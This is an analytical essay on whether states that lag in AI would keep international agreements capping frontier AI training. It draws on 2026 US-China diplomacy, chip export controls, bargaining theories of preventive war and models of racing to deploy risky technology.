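# International AI agreements that lagging states would have reason to keep

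## Which states lag in AI, and what defection would mean

International AI agreements commit governments to common limits on how they develop or use advanced artificial intelligence. A typical proposal caps the computing power used to train a single model, and lets the parties raise the cap once they judge the risks to be under control. No such cap exists yet. The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, have so far agreed to little more than talking and warning each other of accidents. A stricter deal would have to bind both the leading state and those behind it, and the states behind have particular reasons to doubt such a deal.

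A government whose best models trail the leader's by several months has decent reasons to sign a cap on computing power for training. The cap slows the leader and spares the lagging state the expense of a race it will probably lose. If both governments fear losing control of the systems they are building, the cap also protects both. But models will keep improving because the cap does not limit better training data or algorithms, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A year later, the gap will probably have changed. If it has widened, officials in the lagging state must consider whether the leader will soon be able to dictate to them, and whether to act while they still can. If it has shrunk to a few weeks, one secret training run above the cap might put them ahead. Either change gives them a reason to defect that they did not have when they signed.

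An agreement holds while its worst-placed capable member expects more from staying than from its best way of defecting. Defecting here means breaking, evading or leaving the agreement, or attacking another party's AI programme. The worst-placed member matters because once one state that can build frontier systems (the most advanced of their time) leaves, the others lose much of their own reason to stay, even if they were satisfied before. The test covers only capable members because it leaves out those whose departure would change nothing. A government will act on its expectations even if they are wrong. Closing off one way of defecting achieves little if another would benefit the state nearly as much.

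The reasons to stay in an agreement can be weak. Finke considers a pessimistic case in which the signatories cannot switch off one another's AI infrastructure. Material penalties would then do little to constrain the great powers, and states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most when states with advanced AI and states without it still gain from trading with each other, and Finke calls that uncertain. A government that expects the leader to stop needing its trade would lose little by damaging its reputation.

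### Three kinds of lagging state

The states behind the leader have little in common. China is the only nuclear-armed near-peer today. Finke, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson, assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones and that the trend will continue. That lead is shorter than most treaty negotiations. It is also hard to measure with a single number, and Finke notes that what each side wants from an agreement may be sensitive to the size of the lead.

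The gap looks longer in hardware. Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation a developer can carry out. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks, running for weeks or months. Few companies can make the best chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so governments can count and withhold compute more easily than any other ingredient of AI. The United States withholds it through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad.

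Those controls have moved in both directions over the past year. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that Washington eased some of them in the six months before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, including those on the H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia. In November the H200, by then Nvidia's second tier, was still the best chip that China could buy under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while trying to build their own chip industry, and judged the Chinese "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending the controls at the time, so he may have overstated the gap, but his estimate is consistent with China having good models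 and too little hardware to train the next ones.

China can also withhold materials that other countries need. In 2025 it responded to US tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals needed for many high-technology products, and supplies to the United States and other countries fell (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). It later suspended controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026. As long as its nuclear weapons work as a deterrent, China can refuse demands that a weaker state would have to accept.

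Middle powers that hold part of the chip supply chain have little prospect of matching the leader's models on their own, but nobody can easily build a large stock of frontier chips without them. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. South Korea makes advanced memory, and Japan supplies materials and equipment. These countries could undermine an agreement by selling to a cheater or by enforcing the agreement's controls half-heartedly. Their leverage shrinks with every substitute that China or the United States develops at home, so a middle power that expects to become dispensable has a reason to bargain early and to distrust promises of later rewards.

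Most states have no frontier programme, but they matter because they have land, electricity and data centres. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent time on them in third countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop that with a rule that took effect on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American users.

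Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the department named those five because they posed a higher than normal risk of chips ending up with unauthorised users. Tang also describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and which US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The host governments are now losing access to chips over a dispute between other countries. If a treaty gave them nothing, they would be better off continuing to host data centres for Chinese firms.

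Such a state could also advance quickly if it obtained the hardware. Finke describes a country outside an agreement that starts far behind, then acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. Acquiring the chips would be harder than building the data centre. The fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in around four months, and the shortest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is twelve months.

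### Ways of defecting

The options range from things a rival may never notice to open war.

| Form of defection | What the state does | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret development | Trains models above the agreed limit at hidden or mislabelled sites | China; perhaps a rich middle power with enough chips |
| Theft or copying | Steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or trains its own model on a rival's outputs | Mainly China; any state with skilled hackers or developers |
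| Hosting | Lets another party run a forbidden project on its territory, or sells that party the equipment | Supply-chain states; states with no frontier programme |
| Withdrawal | Leaves, with or without proper notice | Any member |
| Cutting corners on safety | Respects the cap but skips tests or safeguards it promised | Any state with serious developers |
| Sabotage | Disrupts a rival's training runs, data centres or suppliers | China; other states with strong cyber forces |
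| War | Attacks to stop the rival's programme | China, at enormous risk to itself |

Withdrawal counts as defection even when a treaty allows it, because the other members lose the same protection whether or not the departing state followed the procedure.

Copying is the route where the facts are most disputed. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The copier needs access to the stronger model but not its stolen weights, and often needs less computing power than the original developer used. This is a problem for an agreement built around a compute cap. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation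 as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In the same report, a US official describes distillation as Washington's main explanation for the narrowing gap, while people who know the Chinese developers call it one cause among several.

If distillation explains most of China's progress, American companies could set China back by closing off access to their models, and Beijing would have a strong reason to keep an agreement that guaranteed some access. If distillation explains only a little, both the threat of losing access and the offer of guaranteed access would matter less to Beijing.

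Cutting corners on safety is easier still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race would push safety practices and regulation towards the lowest standard, and describes current methods of assessing AI as imprecise and often off target. A developer a few months behind could most easily save weeks by testing less, and an outsider would struggle to show that the testing was worse than promised. Drawing on work by James Johnson, Rendall and colleagues also suggest that automating nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A compute cap would not prevent states from automating these decisions.

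Sabotage and war are preventive actions, meant to stop a rival before it grows stronger. Some strategists would make the threat of sabotage a standing policy. A government stands to lose so much from either sabotage or war that it would choose them only if it expected the alternative to be worse, which usually means expecting to end up at the leading state's mercy. It is still unclear whether AI could give the leading state that much power.

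### The dispute over decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to get its way over all rivals and to keep doing so. Some argue that AI could provide such a lead because AI systems may come to improve AI research itself, with each generation speeding up the next. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Systems that can copy themselves would be numerous as well as capable. A short lead would then matter far more than it does now. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress within a decade "seems likely" if AI developers keep scaling up without an agreement to slow down. At that average rate, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace.

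Even six years might not be enough against a nuclear power. The leader would have to be able to destroy or intercept the other side's weapons, and analysts disagree most sharply about whether AI would make that possible. Some whom Rendall and colleagues discuss fear that advanced AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist who studies why states fight, replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other sceptics expect spies to steal any breakthrough before its owner can exploit it, or point out that even brilliant designs still have to be procured and manufactured. None of these arguments has really been tested. Fearon's is probably the most relevant to China, since a decisive lead over Beijing would have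 to overcome its nuclear deterrent, but it is much less reassuring for a state without nuclear weapons.

Meanwhile, governments will act on their beliefs about whether a decisive lead is possible, and either belief can push a lagging state toward an agreement or away from one. A state that thinks such a lead is possible has a strong motive to sign a cap early, because few other things would hold the leader back. It has an equally strong motive to cheat or attack if it doubts that the cap will hold. A state that thinks a decisive lead is impossible can accept second place and keep copying the leader. It has no reason to attack in desperation, but little reason to accept burdensome limits. The two governments may also disagree about where they stand, since nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues observe that fears of a first strike could make states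 quick to attack in a crisis even if the fears were unjustified.

In their judgement, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, Beijing may currently be nearer to the relaxed view, but American leaders are doing little to keep it there. Trump has said publicly that whoever wins AI wins, and Beijing may come to believe this if it hears it often enough from the leading state.

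### The US-China talks of 2026

Diplomacy between the United States and China has so far stopped well short of limits on AI. Its one landmark before 2026 was a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported. The summit also produced a Board of Trade, which appeared to exclude advanced semiconductors, AI, military technology and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

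On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal again excluded chip controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington that week ended with agreement on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November, while *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, said it would take place in November.

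Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither government explained which incidents would justify an alert or what a warning would have to contain. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November talks by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, raised the same problem. It called for agreed risk levels, deadlines and required contents for each notification, and rules for what happens when a party fails to notify. It also called for a larger role for China in AI discussions and for more countries to be heard.

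These commitments barely test whether a lagging state would stay in an agreement. China gives up nothing by remaining in a dialogue and would gain little by leaving, so its participation is weak evidence of how it would treat a cap on training. The talks have also avoided the subject of the chips China cannot buy. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also proclaimed AI's value in global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

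Events in November supported this. On the 10th Bessent said that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On the 16th the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on rented computing power, which took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent reported a more specific agreement between the two presidents, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that American labs had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. More than a week later, neither side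 had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two governments should discuss next, still described the exchange on 24 November as scheduled for that month. It is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

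## Why a state that expects to fall behind may not trust a deal

A cap on training would test trust in a way the US-China dialogue has not. A government that accepted one would give up options now in return for promises its rival must keep for years, during which the balance of power between them might change substantially. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in the context of war. Their theory explains why a state that expects to grow weaker may attack a rival even when the rival offers it decent terms, and much of the theory also applies to cheating on a treaty or leaving it.

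### The bargaining theory of war

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, concluded from this that some peaceful deal should nearly always be better for both. For example, two people have to divide $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

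The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would inflict losses on A and B equal to shares cA and cB of the prize. Any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB then leaves both better off than fighting. The width of this range equals the sum of their losses, so a more destructive war should leave more room for a deal.

Fearon's result assumes that leaders do not like gambling for its own sake, that there is one true probability of victory even if the two sides estimate it differently, and that the two sides can divide the prize. The last assumption looks doubtful for a throne or a holy site. Fearon replies that states can usually add payments or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that states could award even an indivisible prize by a lottery with the same odds as the war.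 Both sides would prefer the lottery because it destroys nothing, but the loser might not accept the result.

### Hidden information and promises nobody can enforce

One reason deals fail is that each side knows things about itself that the other does not. If both people in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split satisfies them both. They could share what they know, but each can gain by exaggerating their strength, and sometimes by hiding it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

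AI developers have similar secrets. A company that shows a rival how capable its unreleased model is may also reveal how it achieved that capability. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

Inspections and better intelligence can narrow gaps in information, but Powell suspects that missing information leaves too many wars unexplained. Civil wars often continue for years after each side has learned how strong the other is. Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted.

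Even when neither side hides anything, a deal that both prefer to conflict can fail because one of them will later gain by breaking it. This is called a commitment problem. According to Fearon, a state that is losing ground attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, though it may not expect the rival ever to attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army, and Austria-Hungary worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint there, but once it had grown stronger, it could have broken the promise and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept that. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, though Fearon does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

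In Fearon's model the rising state makes a new demand in every period, and the other state accepts it or fights. Let p1 be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and p2 its chance from the next period on. Let c be what war costs the declining state, measured against one period's yield of the prize, and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that both states give to the next period relative to this one. The declining state attacks if

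δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

A state that expects to fall behind attacks if the coming shift in power is large relative to the losses from war. This can happen even if neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other.

Concessions can create the same problem if they themselves shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. A middle power would have similar grounds to refuse to give up its control over chip-making equipment, even for a good price, because others pay only while it has that control. Powell finds that such bargaining breaks down when a single concession shifts the balance of power sharply. A series of small concessions is less dangerous because the state making them never loses much of its bargaining power at once.

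### A ten-year example

Suppose a leading state and a lagging state dispute a prize that yields 100 a year for ten years. A war now would do 150 of damage to each side and permanently settle who owns the prize. The lagging state would win with probability 0.4 now, but only 0.05 from year two, when the leader's AI has improved.

War in year one would give the lagging state an expected 400 (0.4 of 1,000), minus 150 in losses from the fighting, for a net 250. Peace is worth at most 100 to it, because the leader can offer the whole of the first year's yield but doesn't have to concede anything after that. In year two, war would give the lagging state an expected 45 from the remaining 900, minus the same 150, so it would accept any terms rather than fight. Because the lagging state knows this in advance, it attacks in year one.

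The leader expects 450 from that war. If it instead paid the lagging state 40 a year for all ten years, it would keep 600 and the lagging state would get 400. Any yearly payment between 25 and 55, kept up for all ten years, would leave both better off than war. But the leader cannot bind itself to pay. In year two it could stop, keep the remaining 360, and face no consequences. Even a leader that intended to pay could not guarantee that its successors would, because they would also be tempted to stop.

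Much depends on which state sets the terms. The rising state does so in the example, as in Fearon's model, but in Powell's version of the preventive war problem, the state losing ground makes the offers. Under Powell's rule, the leader would accept any offer from year two that was worth more than the 705 it could expect from fighting, so the lagging state could keep up to 195 of the remaining 900. Peace would then be worth up to 295 to the lagging state, enough to prevent the war. But if war cost each side only 100, Powell's rule would not prevent it, because war now would be worth 300 to the lagging state and peace at most 245.

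Under Powell's general condition, war follows when the amount the rising state could get by fighting grows by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the prize after subtracting what each side could get by fighting now. In the original example, that amount grows by 255 and the surplus is 300. With the less destructive war, the surplus falls to 200. Fearon's assumption is probably safer for AI, because a treaty can give every member the right to propose new terms but cannot make a much stronger leader accept them.

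Other changes to the numbers can also reverse the decision. In the table the leader sets the terms, as in the original example.

| Change to the example | War now is worth | Peace is worth at most | Better choice for the lagging state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 100 | War |
| Its later chance of winning is 0.35 instead of 0.05 | 250 | 265 | Peace |
| War costs each side 350 | 50 | 100 | Peace |
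| The shift has an even chance of happening | 250 | 205 | War |
| The shift has a one-in-five chance of happening | 250 | 268 | Peace |
| Its chance of winning now is 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 50 | 100 | Peace |

The lagging state prefers peace if its later chance of winning stays above one third, or if war would cost it more than 300. Doubt about whether the shift will come also favours peace, because without the shift the lagging state can still threaten war in year two, and the leader has to concede 210 to prevent it. The lagging state therefore prefers peace as long as it puts the probability of the shift below two in seven, about 29 per cent. So a leader that boasts of approaching superintelligence may make an attack more likely, even if the boast is false.

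The most important consideration for China is that a war with the United States could do it more harm than any gain would justify. Its nuclear weapons also limit how far its bargaining position could fall. Most middle powers could not win such a war even now, so they are more likely to respond by holding on to the leverage they have.

"War" in the example can stand for any costly act that settles the outcome. A secret training run might have a 0.2 chance of success and cost 50, including the expected penalty for getting caught. The run would then be worth 150 to the lagging state, which is still more than peace is worth. A state that would never start a war over AI might well attempt one.

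### How often states attack to prevent a shift

The theory has some historical support, though less than its arithmetic might suggest, since power shifts are common and most do not lead to war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but also cites Jack Levy's argument that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause one.

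One reason for distrust is that a rival may arm in secret. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government chooses to make. Theorists had often attributed large shifts to economic growth, which a government can do little to stop. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If they cannot, a state may hope to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming. Debs and Monteiro have applied the argument to the causes of the Iraq War.

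AI does not fit neatly into either category. Companies build data centres to make money, and a government that stopped them would give up income as well as military power. A threat of war is less likely to deter this investment than to deter a weapons programme. Rivals can also see much of the construction but little of the research on algorithms.

Inspections could reassure a lagging state that would otherwise act on suspicion. But in Debs and Monteiro's argument, transparency prevents war only because the state investing in greater power fears an attack if it goes ahead. If the lagging state is too weak to attack, or too afraid of retaliation, inspections will let it see the gap growing but give it no way to stop that.

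Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred attackers in the way earlier scholars had supposed. States were more likely to attack if they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they accepted serious consequences to stop a programme they saw as a major threat.

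Such attacks are still rare. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate the effect of violent conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. This is good evidence that the effect is positive, but its size is very uncertain because there are so few cases. Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 by rerunning the original code and data, which rules out a calculation error but adds no new cases.

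The targets in Fuhrmann's count also differ from the likely targets in an AI race because their owners had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. China and the United States would each be attacking a nuclear power if they struck the other's data centres. The nuclear cases show that governments will use force to stop a technology they fear, so the possibility should be taken seriously, but they are poor evidence of how often a weaker state would attack a stronger one.

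### The dispute over preventive war and AI

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney expects a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Delaney applies Fearon's two explanations of war to AI and puts more weight on commitment problems. An agreement holds only if breaking it hurts the state that breaks it, and other countries usually punish violations by cutting trade or military cooperation. These penalties already restrain states only slightly, and a leading state whose AI could replace much of what it now buys from others would have even less reason to fear them.

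In the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be low in absolute terms. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

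In this case the leading state would be the attacker, whereas the lagging state is usually expected to be. Once a government had AGI and its rival did not, it would have a clear lead to protect and perhaps better means of protecting it. A lagging state close to catching up would have to worry about an attack as well as the leader's later demands.

Practical problems also make an attack less tempting. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. It questions whether intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war, and finds no obvious point at which to attack. A government could wait too long for proof, or start a war over a model that turns out to be ordinary. But the paper also warns that watching for the critical moment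 could be destabilising, so these problems are not a reason for complacency.

Better defences would also reduce the temptation to attack. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy would make American AI infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In the ten-year example, the lagging state prefers peace once its present chance of winning falls below 0.25, and resilience could lower it that far. But resilience would not make the leader's promises more believable, so the lagging state would still have reason to look for other ways of defecting.

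A lagging state's trust in a deal may also depend on how much it knows about the leader's aims. *Hedging for Better Bets* models states that do not know whether their interests conflict, and finds that a rising state's cooperative signals can dissuade a declining one from war even during a large shift in power.

An outright Chinese attack on the American AI programme looks unlikely while nuclear retaliation remains credible. Expecting one means assuming a shift in power so large that even a nuclear-armed state would have little bargaining power left, and such a shift may not be possible. Sabotage is harder to rule out, because it takes fewer resources and the state responsible can deny it.

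### When a lagging state cuts corners on safety

A lagging state can also gamble on its own technology. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states racing to deploy a powerful technology that could harm both. Each state's knowledge rises through three levels over time, partly by luck. In every period, each state decides whether to wait or deploy, and how powerful a version to use. At a given level of knowledge, a more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. At the top level, a state can deploy safely and is sure to succeed if it gets the first try.

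In the model, both states lose 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the other state loses an amount between 0 and 1, called enmity, which measures how much a state minds its rival winning.

If enmity is moderate, or if the lagging state's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, it doesn't deploy unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the lagging state is capable enough, it deploys what it has and accepts the danger. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish the race before the other side causes a disaster. In that case a tie is safer than a gap, because a lagging state that catches up can get the same performance from a technology it understands better.

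Safety research could also backfire in the model. In one set of calculations with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each deployment has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the lagging state waits until it has caught up. Above 20 per cent, the leader also waits while it is ahead. Cutting the danger of each deployment from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would stop waiting, though large enough improvements would lower it. Reducing enmity never raises the overall risk in the model, which suggests that an agreement could improve safety just by making second place more bearable.

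These results depend on the generous assumptions that each state knows exactly how advanced the other is, research proceeds at a fixed pace, and nobody can attack, inspect or negotiate. The calculations also use the least dangerous of the possible equilibria (stable combinations of strategies), so real governments could do worse. States are assumed to consider a disaster always worse than losing, which excludes a government that would rather risk catastrophe than live under its rival. The main findings still hold under several changes to the model, including more than two racers and disasters that harm only the state responsible.

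### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result by assuming that the rival will deploy if a state waits. Two equally capable states are close to AGI with a value of V. Deploying it costs I and works safely with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are

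First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second.

Suppose AGI is worth 100, deploying it costs 10, and the first state to deploy gets all the value. Deployment has a 50% chance of being safe, and each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe. The state that deploys first expects to lose 60, and the other expects to lose 100. Both would rather be first, so they race, even though each expects to end up worse off than if there were no AGI. If each would lose 400 in a catastrophe instead, the expected losses are 160 and 200, and going first is still better by 40. Tan calls the range of AGI values for which this happens the "suicide region". With the original numbers it runs from 20 to 220, and it widens as the potential catastrophe grows.

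A state that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's has another reason to race, because it believes its victory would make catastrophe less likely. Tan also warns that monitoring could cause trouble late in the race. It lets a state slow down while its rival is clearly far from AGI, but once it shows that the leader is nearly ready, the lagging state may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a guaranteed share of the gains. If the second state received 40 per cent of the value in the example, each would expect to lose 80 whichever went first, so neither would have a reason to hurry.

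Tan's weakest assumption is that the rival deploys anyway, with the same risk of catastrophe, which makes restraint useless. Suppose instead that holding back may persuade the rival to hold back too, and that both states then lose nothing. In the example, waiting is better than deploying first if the rival's chance of deploying is below 60 per cent. Raising the loss from a catastrophe to 400 raises that threshold to 80 per cent, so greater danger now makes restraint easier, the opposite of Tan's result.

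Other models support this objection. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) outweighs the advantage of moving first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas once a race is under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. As support, Tan cites the US-China race, which sped up in 2024 and 2025 despite experts' warnings, but governments that doubted the warnings would have behaved the same way.

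## Harsh and generous terms for the losing side

A race in AI could end with one state far enough ahead to set terms for the others. The terms a lagging state expects affect its behaviour long before anyone writes them down. In the ten-year example, war looked better than peace to the lagging state because the leader would concede nothing after the first year. If the lagging state could count on keeping 17 of each later year's 100, peace would be worth up to 253 to it, slightly more than the 250 it could expect from war.

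Harsh terms after a war may make the loser want revenge, but they may also leave it too weak to take it. Political scientists have compared hundreds of settlements to see which kind lasts, and their results favour terms dictated by the victor more than most advocates of generosity would expect. It is less clear that the terms themselves make these settlements last.

### Satisfied losers and disabled losers

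A settlement can hold because the loser is satisfied with what it got, or because the loser is unable to reopen the matter. Suppose two states fought over a prize worth 100, and the terms leave the loser an amount v. A second war would cost the loser c and give it a chance q of taking the whole prize. The loser has no reason to start that war as long as

100q − c ≤ v

If a second war would do 15 in damage to the loser, terms that leave it 10 hold until its chance of winning rises above 25 per cent, and terms that leave it 35 hold until that chance rises above 50 per cent. So a victor that takes more has to keep the loser weaker for as long as it wants the terms to last.

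Generous and harsh terms can both fail. A satisfied loser may get a new government with larger ambitions, which can use whatever the victor left it to buy weapons. A disabled loser can wait until the victor is distracted or exhausted. In 1808 Napoleon limited the Prussian army to 42,000 men and demanded an indemnity of 140 million francs. Prussia still sent troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812. After that invasion ended in disaster, Prussia declared war on him in March 1813 and rapidly enlarged its army.

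### Do imposed settlements last longer?

Senese and Quackenbush (2003) argued in *Sowing the Seeds of Conflict* that imposed settlements should last longer than negotiated ones. An imposed settlement gives the victor what it wanted, so peace depends only on deterring the loser. After a negotiated settlement, both sides may still want more, so each has to deter the other. Their statistical tests supported the argument.

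Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, tested again how the way a dispute ends affects the peace that follows. They studied 2,973 militarised disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001, including threats and displays of force as well as fighting. They used survival analysis, which estimates the risk that a pair still at peace will clash again. Imposed settlements were the most stable kind. The outcome of the dispute, such as a victory or a stalemate, had no significant effect on how long peace lasted.

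Neither study measured how harsh the terms were. A settlement counts as imposed if one side dictated it, and a victor can dictate mild terms. The findings are therefore better evidence for dictating a settlement than for taking as much as possible.

There is also a selection problem, because states can usually dictate terms only to rivals they have beaten badly, and those rivals are unlikely to fight again soon whatever the terms are. Suppose that 20 per cent of 50 lopsided disputes recur, as do 60 per cent of 50 even ones, regardless of the type of settlement. If the winners impose terms in 40 of the lopsided disputes and 10 of the even ones, and the rest end in negotiation, 28 per cent of the imposed settlements fail, against 52 per cent of the negotiated ones. Imposing terms then looks nearly twice as safe as negotiating, even though it had no effect on whether disputes recurred.

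Quackenbush and Venteicher's result for outcomes partly answers this. If decisive victory explained the peace, victories should have predicted it, and they did not. But "victory" is a coarse category that covers both a won border skirmish and the capture of a capital. Finding no significant effect is also weaker evidence than showing that there is no effect. Some of the stability of imposed settlements probably does come from the loser's weakness.

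The negotiated settlements in these data may be a poor sample as well. The University of Alabama's *Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?*, which describes a project to collect the texts of 416 negotiated settlements, says that tests of this kind record whether the two sides negotiated, not whether they resolved their dispute. If many of the talks settled little, the data would make good agreements look weaker than they are. The subject of the dispute matters too. Quackenbush (2010), in *Territorial Issues and Recurrent Conflict*, observed that research on recurrent conflict had largely ignored whether states were fighting over territory, even though territorial disputes are especially likely to lead to conflict.

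*From conflict to cooperation*, a University of Missouri dissertation, used similar methods and found that negotiated settlements prevented new conflict better when the former enemies formed an alliance. It also found that alliances were more stable after imposed settlements, so it does not simply reverse the earlier results.

### Replacing the loser's government

A victor that doubts the loser's promises can replace the government that makes them. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter 2008) examined every period of peace that followed a ceasefire in a war between states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer when foreigners imposed a new regime at the war's end, while the strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference. The study also tested rival explanations, including changes in the balance of power after the war and the two sides' history of conflict. The benefit of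 a new regime faded over time if the victor installed a puppet, but not if it installed a democracy.

That last finding is discouraging for treaty drafters, but a ceasefire between recent enemies is a poor model for a peacetime agreement between states.

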